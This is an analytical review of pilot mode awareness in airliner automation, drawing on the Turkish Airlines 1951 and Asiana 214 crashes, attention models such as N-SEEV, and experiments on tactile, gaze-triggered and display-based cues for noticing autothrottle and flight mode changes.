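Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* reports that a New York Times investigation found "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments" at Boeing. In its published report, the Board argues that Boeing should have recognized a safety problem in 2004 and warned airlines. But its formal conclusion about the cause lists the altimeter fault, the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch, and the mishandled recovery.

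The Board also faulted the late turn towards the runway, which hid the autothrottle's behaviour and added to the crew's workload. In poor visibility, Turkish Airlines required crews to abandon an approach that was not stable by 1,000 feet, but this crew continued.

### How Asiana 214's autothrottle came to be in HOLD

In RETARD mode, the 737's autothrottle closes the throttles. In HOLD mode, the 777's autothrottle cuts power to the motors that move the thrust levers, so the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. Cox, the NTSB investigator responsible for operational factors in the case, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing designed HOLD to let pilots adjust thrust by hand without switching the autothrottle off.

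In SPD mode, the autothrottle controls airspeed with thrust. In FLCH SPD (flight level change) mode, which works like the 737's LVL CHG, the autopilot controls airspeed and the autothrottle sets thrust for a climb or descent.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. His instructor, the pilot monitoring, was supervising a trainee for the first time. The runway's glideslope signal was out of service, and the aircraft was several hundred feet too high. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the loss of speed control to this sequence:

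1. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet on the mode control panel, ready for a possible go-around.
2. Less than a minute later, he selected FLCH SPD to descend faster. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, below the selected altitude, so the automation began a climb and the throttles moved forward.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The autothrottle responded to this override by changing to HOLD.
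4. He asked for the flight directors to be off. His instructor switched off only one. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to SPD and held the approach speed.

According to Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot setting. The last step was an informal Asiana practice, and *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the case, notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention it. The crew thus came close to restoring speed control by accident.

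The times below come from the extracts of the NTSB report in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (2020).

| Time | Autothrottle label | Thrust levers | Airspeed | What the crew said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | SPD changed to THR | Began to advance | About 172 knots | No callout of FLCH SPD |
| 11:26:33 | THR changed to HOLD | Idle | Between 169 and 165 knots | "Flight director"; "check" |
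| 11:26:40 | HOLD | Idle | Falling | "Flight director off" |
| 11:27:15 | HOLD | Idle | 137 knots, the selected speed | "Landing checklist" |
| 11:27:20 | HOLD | Idle | 134 knots | "On glide path sir" |
| 11:27:34 | HOLD | Idle | About 120 knots | "It's low"; "yeah" |
| 11:27:39 | HOLD | Idle | 114 knots | A caution chime sounded |
| 11:27:43 | HOLD, then THR | Pushed forward by the instructor | About 110 knots | "Speed" |
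| 11:27:50 | THR | Forward | 106 knots at impact | "Go around", two seconds earlier |

The box around HOLD would have lasted ten seconds, until 11:26:43. During that time the pilots were busy discussing the flight director, agreeing on a target speed, entering it and switching off one flight director. The label itself remained on display for more than a minute.

### Whether HOLD would have warned them

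Unlike the Turkish crew, the three pilots in Asiana's cockpit survived and could answer questions. None recalled seeing the autothrottle labels change, and the NTSB concluded that none had noted the change to HOLD. Their testimony is better evidence than a recording in which nobody mentions the mode, but it depends on memory. The pilot flying could not recall whether he had pressed the FLCH SPD button, so he could also have glanced at the FMA and forgotten.

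The NTSB thought the instructor was probably attending to the flaps when the modes changed. The pilot flying had not called out "flight level change", as Asiana's procedures required, so the instructor had no spoken cue either. Less than three minutes earlier, the instructor had called out "V/S" when the pitch mode changed.

Looking at HOLD might not have helped, because the same label had been displayed earlier in the approach, when the aircraft was descending in FLCH SPD with the autopilot on. It was harmless then because the autopilot was controlling airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, HOLD meant that no automatic system was controlling speed. To tell the two situations apart, a pilot had to read the autothrottle label together with the pitch mode and the autopilot status.

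The pilot flying did not understand the mode well enough to do this. Albright reproduces interviews in which the pilot said the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He also believed it would resume control as soon as a pilot who had moved the levers by hand let go of them. A pilot with these beliefs could have read HOLD correctly and still expected the throttles to advance at 137 knots.

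Several of his colleagues were also unsure about the mode. When investigators described a similar sequence to Asiana instructors, one predicted that the autothrottle would stay in SPD, another did not know, and two correctly said it would change to HOLD. A simulator instructor who had trained Asiana's pilots since 2006 said he learned that HOLD removed the low-speed protection only when Boeing updated its manual in 2012.

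According to Cox, the manual was unclear, the training slides left out the exception, and the simulator exercise did not demonstrate it. One instructor had had this problem in flight and taught his students about it, including the accident pilot. The pilot evidently did not benefit from that lesson during the accident flight, which resembles the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods saw in pilots learning the 737-300.

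The autothrottle's design made this gap in knowledge more dangerous. The 777 can normally engage its autothrottle by itself when the aircraft gets too slow, a feature pilots call wake-up, but this does not work in HOLD. With the flaps at 30, the threshold for wake-up was 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. The aircraft slowed to that speed about 20 seconds before impact. Investigators found that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided it, so a working wake-up might well have saved the aircraft.

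Asiana accepted that its pilots had let the speed fall, but said they had "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle was no longer maintaining it, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777’s Autothrottle Design* (2014). The airline had an interest in sharing the blame. But AIN's *Asiana 214* reported that other 777 operators also described HOLD as poorly understood, and Lowy and Mendoza (2014) reported for the Associated Press that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle.

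The NTSB gave the probable cause as the badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. It did not list a missed FMA label as the probable cause. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, Boeing's inadequate description of it, Asiana's training and supervision, poor communication between the pilots, and fatigue. Asiana also encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, which gave them little practice at flying by hand.

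### Airspeed as the second line of defence

Both crews had an early warning on the FMA. RETARD appeared at least 60 seconds before the Turkish aircraft fell below its selected speed, and HOLD appeared 42 seconds before the Asiana aircraft did. During those periods, neither crew had a low airspeed reading to alert them.

Both crews were also slow to respond when the airspeed indicator then showed the problem. The Turkish aircraft was below its selected speed for 24 seconds before the stall warning, and the Asiana aircraft for 28 seconds before the instructor advanced the throttles. The pilots were not watching airspeed closely enough to be protected by judging the automation from what the aircraft does, though Dekker's argument that crews judge it this way may describe normal flying well.

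The accidents therefore show what happens when a crew misses both the mode label and the falling airspeed. A crew that missed only the label would have landed. Cox points out that Asiana 214 would have reached the runway with normal approach thrust from 500 feet, whatever the pilots believed about HOLD.

The position of the thrust levers was another clue. Boeing's levers move when the autothrottle changes thrust, and Albright argues that a pilot with a hand on them would have felt that they were at idle. Nobody recorded where the pilot's hand was. He had pulled the levers back himself, so he would have had to notice that they were staying there. The Turkish crew had the same difficulty.

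Both investigations recommended better low-speed warnings. The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and the US and European regulators to assess an audible warning and to make it mandatory if it worked. At Amsterdam, the amber airspeed box had flashed for nine seconds and the crew had not responded. The Board also called for a more reliable altimeter, better autothrottle behaviour when the altimeter is wrong, and regular practice in recovering from a stall.

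The Asiana aircraft had an audible low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruise. It sounded at 124 feet, 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB wanted an alert for approaches that accounted for speed, height and the time engines need to produce thrust. It also called for simpler automation and better training in how the automation works. One of its four recommendations to Asiana concerned mode selections and callouts. The accident later prompted work on redesigning the mode display.

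### How often pilots miss modes in airline service

Two accidents can't show how common the problem is. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the US government and the aviation industry, studied 18 accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of the aircraft's attitude or energy. It repeatedly found confusion about the automation.

The team chose events that had gone wrong, so its analysis can help show what such events have in common, but not how often a missed mode leads to one. Suppose crews miss a mode on a million flights and recover on all but ten. Researchers who studied only those ten would find a missed mode every time, but they would not see the 999,990 flights on which the crew recovered.

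De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed Dutch airline pilots and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year, but a surprise is not the same as a missed mode change. A pilot who reads VNAV ALT and misunderstands it may be surprised without having missed the label, while one who misses a routine change to ALT HOLD because he never looks at it will probably not be surprised. The estimate also depends on what pilots remember and on what each of them counts as a surprise.

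By a rough estimate, a pilot who flies 300 flights a year would encounter 10,500 mode changes, at the 35 per flight of the Amsterdam to London study. If the pilot failed to look at 40% of them, there would be 4,200 unchecked changes for every three surprises. Airline flying may differ from the simulator, but the gap is so large that most unchecked changes must pass without the pilot noticing anything wrong.

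Voluntary incident reports, such as those US pilots send confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, have a different weakness. Researchers search these collections for mode confusion, and the narratives are useful for learning how an error developed. But a pilot has to notice a problem and decide it is worth reporting, and researchers do not know how many similar flights produced no report.

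The Dutch Safety Board compared recorded flight data with maintenance records for the aircraft that later crashed. The data showed 148 false altimeter readings over ten months and 1,143 flights, while the maintenance records list only 16 altimeter faults over about 14 months. Even if all 16 fell within the ten months, that is about one report for every nine false readings. Some of the readings were too high to appear on the pilots' displays, so crews could not have reported them all.

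Pilots also failed to report events that had changed the mode. The aircraft had entered RETARD too early on two flights before the accident. The crew made no entry in the technical log either time, because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground or did not return on the next flight. Turkish Airlines received 550 safety reports from its pilots in 2008, and none mentioned RETARD during an approach.

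Reporting can also change after an accident. Boeing received two reports of unwanted RETARD on its newer 737s in all of 2008, then five in roughly the first half of 2009. The failure may have become more common, or airlines may have started looking for it, and the counts alone don't show which.

To calculate how many mode changes pilots miss per flight, researchers would need to know every mode change on a representative set of flights and whether each pilot noticed it. Flight recorders can supply the mode changes, but finding out what pilots noticed would require eye trackers on ordinary airline flights and some test of whether a pilot who looked at the label understood it.

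## Why changes go unnoticed, and attempts to make them more noticeable

Nobody has the data to count missed mode changes in airline service, but researchers have built a model that predicts which changes pilots are likely to miss. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, call it N-SEEV (noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value). Gaze records from the 747-400 study, which Wickens also worked on, helped to validate the model.

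### How the model predicts a miss

N-SEEV simulates a pilot's gaze, which shifts around the cockpit about twice a second. Where it moves next depends on a weighted sum of four factors, the same four that Jarvis used to explain why two pilots watch the same instruments. The researchers then make an event appear in the cockpit. The time the simulated pilot takes to notice it depends on the event's salience, expectancy and value, and on how far the gaze is from it.

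In the 747-400 study, for example, the FMA's pitch label changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV ALT just after the pilot has typed a new cruise altitude.

| Factor | Meaning in the model | At the change to VNAV ALT |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How much the event stands out from its background | Three letters change and a green box appears |
| Effort | How far the eyes have to travel between displays | The keypad is well below the FMA |
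| Expectancy | How often something changes in that place | Low, because modes rarely change in cruise |
| Value | How much the event matters to an important task | High, because the mode decides whether the aircraft will descend |
| Distance from gaze | How far the event is from where the eye is resting | Large while the pilot is typing |

In the model, a run counts as a miss if the eye does not land on the event within 7.5 seconds. The researchers repeat the simulation 1,000 times, with the eye in different places when the event occurs. The predicted miss rate is the share of runs that are misses.

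A simplified calculation shows how much the chance of missing the FMA depends on whether the green box draws the eye. In 7.5 seconds the eye makes 15 fixations. Suppose the box has no effect on where the eye goes, and 2.5% of fixations land on the FMA, in line with the share of time the 747-400 pilots spent looking at it. The chance that all 15 fixations land elsewhere is then about 68%. If the box raised each fixation's chance of landing on the FMA to 10%, the chance that all 15 miss it would fall to about 21%.

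The model assumes that pilots notice whatever they look at, so it cannot explain the 747-400 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and left it engaged. The researchers also have to assign a number to the label's value, and a pilot who does not know what VNAV ALT does would have little reason to rate the label as highly as they do.

The scanning part of the model accounted for 75% of the variation in how long the 747-400 pilots looked at different areas. For the noticing part, the researchers adjusted the model's settings to match the noticing times and miss rates from an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in which people tried to spot simulated FMA changes. The correlations were above 0.95, but they are limited evidence for the model because its settings were fitted to the same data.

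### A test against 25 simulator studies

Predicting results from other experiments is a better test of the model. Wickens and colleagues collected 25 studies in which pilots in a realistic simulator met an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway, a warning light or a severe weather alert. They pooled the events across studies, so that larger studies counted for more, and found that pilots missed 32% of them.

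The researchers called the first surprise in an experiment a black swan and separated it from later surprises, which pilots had more reason to expect.

| Where the event appeared | First surprise missed | Later surprise missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots who had already encountered one surprising event missed far fewer later events outside the cockpit, but the earlier surprise made no difference for events inside it, where the FMA is. This puzzled the researchers, who suspected that the two sets of cockpit studies also differed in other ways. Another possible explanation is that pilots who expect trouble outside know where to look, while trouble in the cockpit could appear on any of a dozen displays.

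*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), a shorter conference paper on the same project, gives miss rates of 55% for events outside the cockpit and 19% for events inside it. The journal article gives 29% and 39%, which reverses the order. The article is the fuller account, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say whether pilots are better at spotting events inside or outside.

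The pooled studies also show that a compelling display can make pilots miss events elsewhere. A "highway in the sky" display shows the intended route on the instrument panel as a path to fly along. Pilots using one missed 55% of first unexpected events outside the aircraft, compared with 33% for pilots without one.

To test N-SEEV, the researchers compared its predictions with six of these miss rates. They contrasted later surprises outside and inside, first and later surprises outside, and conditions with and without the highway display. The correlation between predicted and actual miss rates was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the actual rate, and four were within seven.

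The correlation is based on only six data points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.2 to 0.97. The data points are also not fully independent, because the 23% figure appears in two of the comparisons. A guess of 38% for every condition would have been within 17 percentage points each time. The model correctly predicted the direction of all three differences, but it predicted a gap of only about 10 percentage points between first and later surprises outside, when the actual gap was 27.

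The 7.5-second limit is another weakness. Wickens and colleagues say their only firm basis for it was that it gave the best fit to the earlier FMA experiment and the best correlation with the pooled studies. This means they used the pooled studies to help justify a setting that those studies were supposed to test.

None of this shows how often pilots miss a mode change, because the pooled events were mostly hazards and warnings. The model is more useful for explaining why a mode change is easy to miss. The change is small and appears where pilots rarely expect one, while they are looking at something else.

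### Complacency or a sensible use of time

Accident investigators often describe a missed mode as a failure of monitoring. Peysakhovich, Lefrançois and colleagues (2018), in *The Neuroergonomics of Aircraft Cockpits*, argue that automation can make crews complacent, meaning that they rely on it too much and stop checking their instruments properly. They cite an NTSB review of major accidents involving flight crews between 1978 and 1990, more than 80% of which involved inadequate monitoring or cross-checking.

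The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a change does not show that a pilot was complacent. A pilot cannot watch every display at once, and a display that rarely shows anything useful should be checked less often, so even a pilot who divides their attention perfectly will miss some changes. To show complacency, there must be evidence that the pilot looked less often than they should have.

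A pilot who glanced at the FMA exactly once every 30 seconds would see every new label within half a minute. But a study with a 20-second window would record a miss after a third of mode changes, which is about what the 747-400 study found. The 747-400 pilots did not scan this regularly, but we could not tell that from their miss rate alone.

How often a pilot should look at the FMA also depends on how serious the consequences of missing something could be. A glance takes less than half a second, and Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214 crashed after their crews failed to act on a mode that had been displayed for over a minute. A pilot might reasonably check the FMA even if it almost never matters, because missing the rare exception can be fatal.

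Misses are hardest to excuse when the pilot has just selected the mode. The pilot knows when the label should change and needs only a single glance to check it, yet the 747-400 pilots skipped that glance about a third of the time. Moray and Inagaki's argument is still a partial defence, because if the button nearly always does what the pilot wants, the pilot rarely learns anything new from the glance.

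To settle the dispute, researchers would need to work out how often pilots should look at each display before measuring how often they do. They could calculate the right rate from how often the display changes, how serious a missed change would be and how much attention other tasks need. If pilots looked often enough and still missed mode changes, the problem would be with the display. The complacency view would fit better if they looked too rarely despite having time to look more.

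An experiment could also vary how often the automation enters the wrong mode. Pilots who divide their attention sensibly should look at the FMA more when errors become common, and less when other tasks become urgent. If pilots kept neglecting it despite frequent errors and a light workload, over-reliance would be a more likely explanation.

The evidence is mixed on whether pilots who miss changes are using their attention well. In the Lyon go-around, several of the pilots monitoring who missed a deviation were busy with the flaps or the mode control panel. In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots missed calls during quiet periods because their minds had wandered, which is harder to defend as a good use of attention. N-SEEV cannot settle the question because its developers chose settings that reproduced how pilots actually scan, whether or not that scanning is good.

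It makes sense for airlines to tell pilots to look at the flight mode annunciator (FMA) more often if pilots are neglecting it. If pilots are already using their time well, extra looks will take time from something else, and a better remedy is for manufacturers to provide a display that attracts attention only when it changes.

### The box and its surroundings

The box around a new label is the existing attempt to make mode changes more noticeable. An object that suddenly appears at the edge of vision can draw a pilot's eyes involuntarily.

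This works less well on a busy display. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter describes an experiment by the team that ran the 2004 study. Detection fell significantly when a cue appeared among moving objects of a similar colour, which she says is the usual situation on a modern flight deck.

When the mode changes, a green box appears around green text on the primary flight display (PFD), near speed and altitude scales that roll up and down. A sudden change stands out most when nothing else in view is changing, so the box should be easiest to notice in steady cruise, when the scales barely move, and harder to notice in a climb or descent, when many of the mode changes happen. A designer who tested the box on a still picture of the display would therefore overestimate how well it works.

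### Cues at the edge of vision and on the wrist

Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tried making the visual cue stronger. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and had to report mode changes they had not commanded, along with other events such as nearby traffic. One group had the current FMA, another had a more conspicuous version, and a third had a coloured strip across the bottom of both screens. The researchers varied the difficulty of the flying, from watching the autopilot to managing the automation.

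Pilots with either new display detected more of the mode changes and did no worse at tracking the flight path or spotting traffic. The cues used different colours for two kinds of mode change, and the pilots misidentified only one of 576. But they still missed many changes altogether, which Sarter attributes partly to the moving, similarly coloured background.

A vibration avoids this problem because pilots can feel it wherever they are looking. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested 21 flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 flying hours, in three equal groups. One group had only visual cues, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and the third had both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while those who felt the vibration noticed nearly all of them. Pilots who felt the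 vibration were also usually about a second faster, and in one case responded in about two seconds instead of five.

The vibration's advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest, which is when they are most likely to miss a visual cue. Its location also indicated the kind of change, with the inside of the wrist used for one kind and the outside for another. Pilots misinterpreted only seven of 168 vibrations.

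The vibration came at only two locations on the wrist, and an airliner has far more than two modes. A pilot who felt it would still have to read the FMA and understand the label. Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when using that arm to work the controls, and Sarter warned that the aircraft's own vibration might mask it.

Mode changes were easier to notice in these experiments than they would be on an airline flight, because the pilots had to report them and were waiting for them. This probably helps explain why the group with visual cues alone detected 83% of changes, while the 747-400 and 737 pilots looked at the FMA after only about 60%. The pilots with vibration also knew what kind of cue to expect. Sarter points out that people who expect a signal through one sense detect it faster through that sense but are worse at detecting signals through other senses. Vibration might not work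 as well for an airline pilot who hadn't felt it in weeks.

If the buzz came after every mode change, the pilot would get too many signals. There would be about 35 on a flight from Amsterdam to London, as there would be if crews had to call out every change, and more than half would be for changes the pilots had just made.

### Alerts for changes the pilot has not seen

An eye tracker could reduce unnecessary cues by checking whether the pilot has already looked. Peysakhovich and colleagues describe an incident in which this might have helped. In September 2010, a Flybe Dash 8 was approaching Exeter when part of the captain's flight display failed. He switched to another air data source, which disengaged two automation modes, including the one meant to capture the selected altitude. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went more than 700 feet below that altitude before a terrain warning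 alerted them.

They propose limiting how long both pilots can go without looking at each important instrument. If the pilots exceed the limit, the aircraft would give a spoken reminder. They also suggest briefly hiding a display that a pilot has stared at for too long, such as the flap indicator during a go-around. This seems riskier, because the pilot may have a good reason to stare at it.

Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built a system that takes account of what has changed as well as where the pilot looked. It works in four steps:

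1. Each time the pilot looks at an indication, the computer stores the value on display.
2. It compares the stored value with the current one. For a number, it calculates 1 − e^(−d/c), where d is the difference and c is a difference that would matter for the task.
3. If the result stays above 0.6 for a few seconds, a computer voice names the indication, for example "altitude".
4. When the pilot looks at it, the stored value updates and the result returns to zero.

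For altitude, the researchers set c at 200 feet, so the system gave an alert when the altitude had differed for two seconds by about 183 feet from the last value the pilot saw. For a text label, the difference is either 0 or 1. If c is also set at 1, any change gives a result of 0.63, just enough to trigger an alert. An FMA version would store "VNAV PTH", detect a change to "VNAV ALT", and give an alert if the pilot did not look in time.

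Schwerd and Schulte did not test autopilot modes. Ten pilots flew a simulated fast jet by hand, holding a set altitude and speed and following a route while gusts pushed them off their targets. Their experience ranged from 500 to 29,000 hours. Each flew for half an hour without alerts and then half an hour with them. The researchers measured how long pilots took to look at each change:

| Change | Without alerts | With alerts |
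|---|---|---|
| Altitude disturbed | 0.93 s | 0.83 s |
| Speed disturbed | 1.25 s | 1.09 s |
| New leg of the route | 1.01 s | 1.70 s |
| New warning | 3.96 s | 1.23 s |
| New message | 7.93 s | 3.18 s |

The last two rows are the closest to a mode change, because an indicator changes once and then stays the same. The alerts helped mainly by preventing a few very long delays. Pilots usually looked before an alert was due, so the alert could not have sped up their typical response. But each condition had only 20 warnings and 54 messages, so a few slow responses could have a large effect on the average.

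Every pilot flew without alerts first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The experiment also compared the alerts with no support, rather than with a simple chime for every new message, which might have worked just as well. It measured whether pilots looked, but not whether they understood what they saw.

A newer experiment gives some idea of how much practice can matter. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 people, mostly students in military training, commanded three simulated drones protecting a convoy. If a participant did not look at an important change within three seconds, the display showed a message or a flashing red box. Half the participants had this help in their first trial and the others in their second.

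Overall, people scored higher with the cues, but the gain was clear only among those who had the cues in the second trial. Those who had them first did about equally well in both trials. We would expect this pattern if the cues and practice helped about equally, because the two effects would add together in the group that had the cues second and cancel out in the group that had them first. If the same was true of Schwerd and Schulte's pilots, practice accounted for about half of their improvement.

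Jei and colleagues also report that 88% of participants did not notice the cues. They take this as a sign that the help was unobtrusive, which may be right, but it also makes it less certain that the cues caused the improvement. The drone task used large, widely spaced displays and involved no flying, so it provides little evidence of how well gaze-triggered cues would work for a small label on a PFD.

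### False alerts and certified aircraft

Several of Schwerd and Schulte's pilots said they lost trust in the system after a few alerts that seemed pointless. The system checked only whether pilots had seen a change, not whether anything was wrong, so it sometimes interrupted pilots who were flying within their limits. The pilots didn't know how it worked, which made these alerts more confusing. Some pilots who were already overloaded became more stressed. An earlier cockpit system by Lounis and colleagues, which gave a spoken alert when a pilot's gaze differed from a standard pattern, had the same problem. It drew pilots' eyes to the right instruments, but their flying did not improve.

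An FMA alert would probably cause many more unnecessary interruptions. If it sounded whenever one pilot had not looked at the FMA within 20 seconds of a change, a pilot who missed 40% of changes would get about 14 alerts on a flight like those from Amsterdam to London. If it sounded only when both pilots had missed a change, there would be five or six alerts per flight, assuming their misses were unrelated, but nearly all would still concern harmless changes.

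A designer could restrict the alerts to modes that conflict with the flight plan, such as VNAV ALT just before the planned descent. But software that can recognise such a conflict could warn the crew without tracking their eyes. The eye tracker would then mainly serve to withhold a warning when a pilot had already looked at the annunciator, and the 747-400 study casts doubt on withholding it for that reason.

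Pilots might also check the FMA less often without prompting if they trust the aircraft to report every mode they miss. By Moray and Inagaki's reasoning, this would be a sensible response to a reliable alert, but it would leave the crew more exposed when the alert failed.

In Schwerd and Schulte's experiment, the eye tracker was off by about one degree on average, or 1.5 centimetres on a screen 80 centimetres away. They could tolerate this because they had placed their indications far apart. On a primary flight display, a tracker with the same error could record a look at the attitude display as a look at the flight mode annunciator, and the system would then withhold an alert that the pilot needed.

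Eye trackers would also be hard to certify. Peysakhovich and colleagues explain that even a system whose failure would have only minor effects may fail no more than once in a thousand. In 2018, eye trackers could not meet that limit, because changing light and head positions sometimes kept them from finding the pilot's eyes. The limit is between one in a million and one in a billion for a system that could take control of the aircraft, because its failure might be catastrophic.

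They expected the first gaze-based alerts in cockpits within a decade, but did not expect aircraft to take control based on a pilot's gaze for at least 20 years. Eye trackers can be useful sooner in training simulators, where an instructor can replay a pilot's gaze after the session and point out any mode changes the pilot missed.

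## Moving the mode display or tying it to flight data

A stronger cue can make a pilot look at the FMA, but the 747-400 study showed that looking may not be enough. Some designers have therefore moved mode information to where pilots already look, and others have replaced the mode's name with a description of what the aircraft is doing.

One reason to move the FMA is that pilots report using it less than the speed and altitude scales. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) surveyed 203 pilots of the MD-11 airliner. Only 59% said they always or usually used the FMA to tell what the vertical guidance was doing, while 98% used the speed scale for the commanded speed and 94% used the altitude scale for the commanded altitude.

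### An annunciator beside the mode buttons

The mode control panel is on the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen, so an FMA there would be next to the mode buttons. Li, White and colleagues (2016) tried putting the FMA at the far left of the panel in a 747-400 simulator (*The evaluation of pilot’s situational awareness during mode changes on flight mode*).

The participants were three commercial pilots with 1,242 to 2,400 hours, eight private pilots with 50 to 185 hours, and fourteen avionics engineers with at most ten hours. Six people's eye-tracking data were unusable, so at least eight of the remaining nineteen were engineers. Nine people had the mode labels on the primary flight display and ten had them on the panel. Each person hand-flew a two-and-a-half-minute approach twice and called out any mode change they noticed. A researcher switched on a label after 50 seconds and changed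 it after 90.

The two groups looked at the FMA about equally often, averaging 16 and 17 fixations. The average fixation lasted 0.34 seconds on the PFD and 0.28 seconds on the panel. Li and colleagues call this difference significant in one passage and a trend in another. With groups this small and so much variation within them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues also found larger pupils in the PFD group, which they took as a sign of higher workload.

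In their discussion, the researchers do not compare how many changes each group called out. Some participants made correct callouts even though the eye tracker recorded hardly any looks at the FMA. They suggest that these participants used peripheral vision and remembered the three labels that could appear. An airline pilot would have far more labels to tell apart.

The participants also never pressed a mode button, which is when the new position should help most. The results therefore do not show whether pilots would check their own selections more often if the label were beside the button. All the participants sat in the left-hand seat, but a co-pilot on the right would have to look across the cockpit to read a label at the far left of the panel.

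### Green borders around the controlled values

A second design keeps the FMA where it is and adds a green border around each value the automation is controlling, such as airspeed, altitude or heading. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, explain the idea with the Boeing 777. To find out from the FMA whether the automation is controlling the airspeed, a pilot has to:

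1. Read the autothrottle label.
2. Know whether that mode controls speed. SPD does, but HOLD and THR do not.
3. If it does not, read the pitch label.
4. Know whether the pitch mode controls speed, as FLCH SPD and VNAV SPD do.
5. Check that the autopilot is engaged, since the pitch mode cannot move the nose without it.

With the new display, the pilot only has to see whether the airspeed has a border around it. On Asiana 214, the border would have disappeared when the autopilot was off and the autothrottle was in HOLD. The crew would still have had to notice that it was gone, which may be harder than noticing something new.

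The border would not have helped the 747-400 pilots in VNAV ALT, because the altitude would have had the same border in VNAV PTH. The border shows what the automation is controlling now but doesn't show what it will do at the descent point.

Researchers at Cranfield University published a first trial in 2018. Twenty people watched five flight scenarios with each display, acting as the pilot monitoring. Twelve had some flying experience, from basic training to serving as an airline captain, and eight were aerospace professionals with none. The group averaged 946 flight hours, but one person had 11,000 and the other nineteen averaged about 420.

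Participants called out mode changes, every 10-knot change in speed and every 100-foot change in altitude. The published results cover gaze, pupil size and workload but do not include a count of the callouts. Fixations were shorter with the borders. After allowing for other factors, the choice of display accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in fixation length and 42% of that in rated workload. Pupil size did not differ significantly.

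The 2020 paper by Li and colleagues does count callouts. Its twenty participants had between 40 and 11,000 flight hours, averaging 1,887, and the paper does not report how many flew for airlines. They watched an edited video of an approach to London Gatwick once with each display, in varying order. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

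| Measure | Standard display | Green borders | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.21 |
| Average fixation | 0.46 s | 0.39 s | 0.87 |
| Number of fixations | 73.6 | 81.9 | 0.67 |
| Pupil size | 93.2 | 86.6 | 1.07 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 0.41 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 0.40 |
| Time pressure, out of 100 | 50.8 | 44.5 | 0.27 |

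The paper does not report how many callouts were possible. Its list of modes shows changes at five points, with two labels changing together at one of them, for a total of six label changes. The reported spread of scores is too wide for a maximum of five. If the maximum was six, participants called out 58% of changes with the standard display and 80% with the borders.

The improvement in callouts is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.023, but its test statistic implies a value well below 0.001.

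The two trials report different data sets. The first included people with no flying hours and used five scenarios, while everyone in the second had at least 40 hours and watched only one scenario. The average ages were 28 and 33. But some people may have taken part in both trials, since the oldest participant in each was 47 and the most experienced had 11,000 hours. The trials also used the same display design, type of eye tracker and set of tasks, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

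### Why a shorter look is not a caught error

Li and colleagues interpret shorter fixations as faster understanding, which may be right, but pilots also look for less time when they take in less. Shorter looks tended to go with poorer recall in the study by Diez and colleagues, and with failure to notice false labels in the 747-400 study.

The increase in the number of fixations adds little evidence, because both versions of the video were the same length and shorter fixations leave room for more of them. Multiplying the average number of fixations by their average duration gives about 34 seconds of total fixation time with the standard display and 32 with the borders.

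Pupil size is even harder to interpret, because pupils widen with mental effort but also narrow in brighter light. The researchers kept the room lighting constant, but the borders added bright lines to the screen. Workload ratings can also mislead, because a pilot who has not noticed a wrong mode has no extra work and may feel less busy than one who has.

The callouts are the best evidence for the borders, since they show that people reported more changes. But people only had to read out the new labels, not explain what they meant. Near the end of the video, for example, the labels for following the two landing beams changed to HDG HOLD and V/S. A pilot on a real approach would need to recognise that the aircraft was no longer following the beams and respond.

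The participants were also expecting changes and had no aircraft to fly. The borders might help busy airline crews more, because they put the information where crews already look. They might also help less, if crews got used to the borders and stopped noticing them.

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested whether pilots would catch a wrong mode. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches by commanding a descent angle. On one approach, the experimenter engaged vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended much too fast. Ten of the twelve did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was significantly below the glidepath. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is about 52% to 98%.

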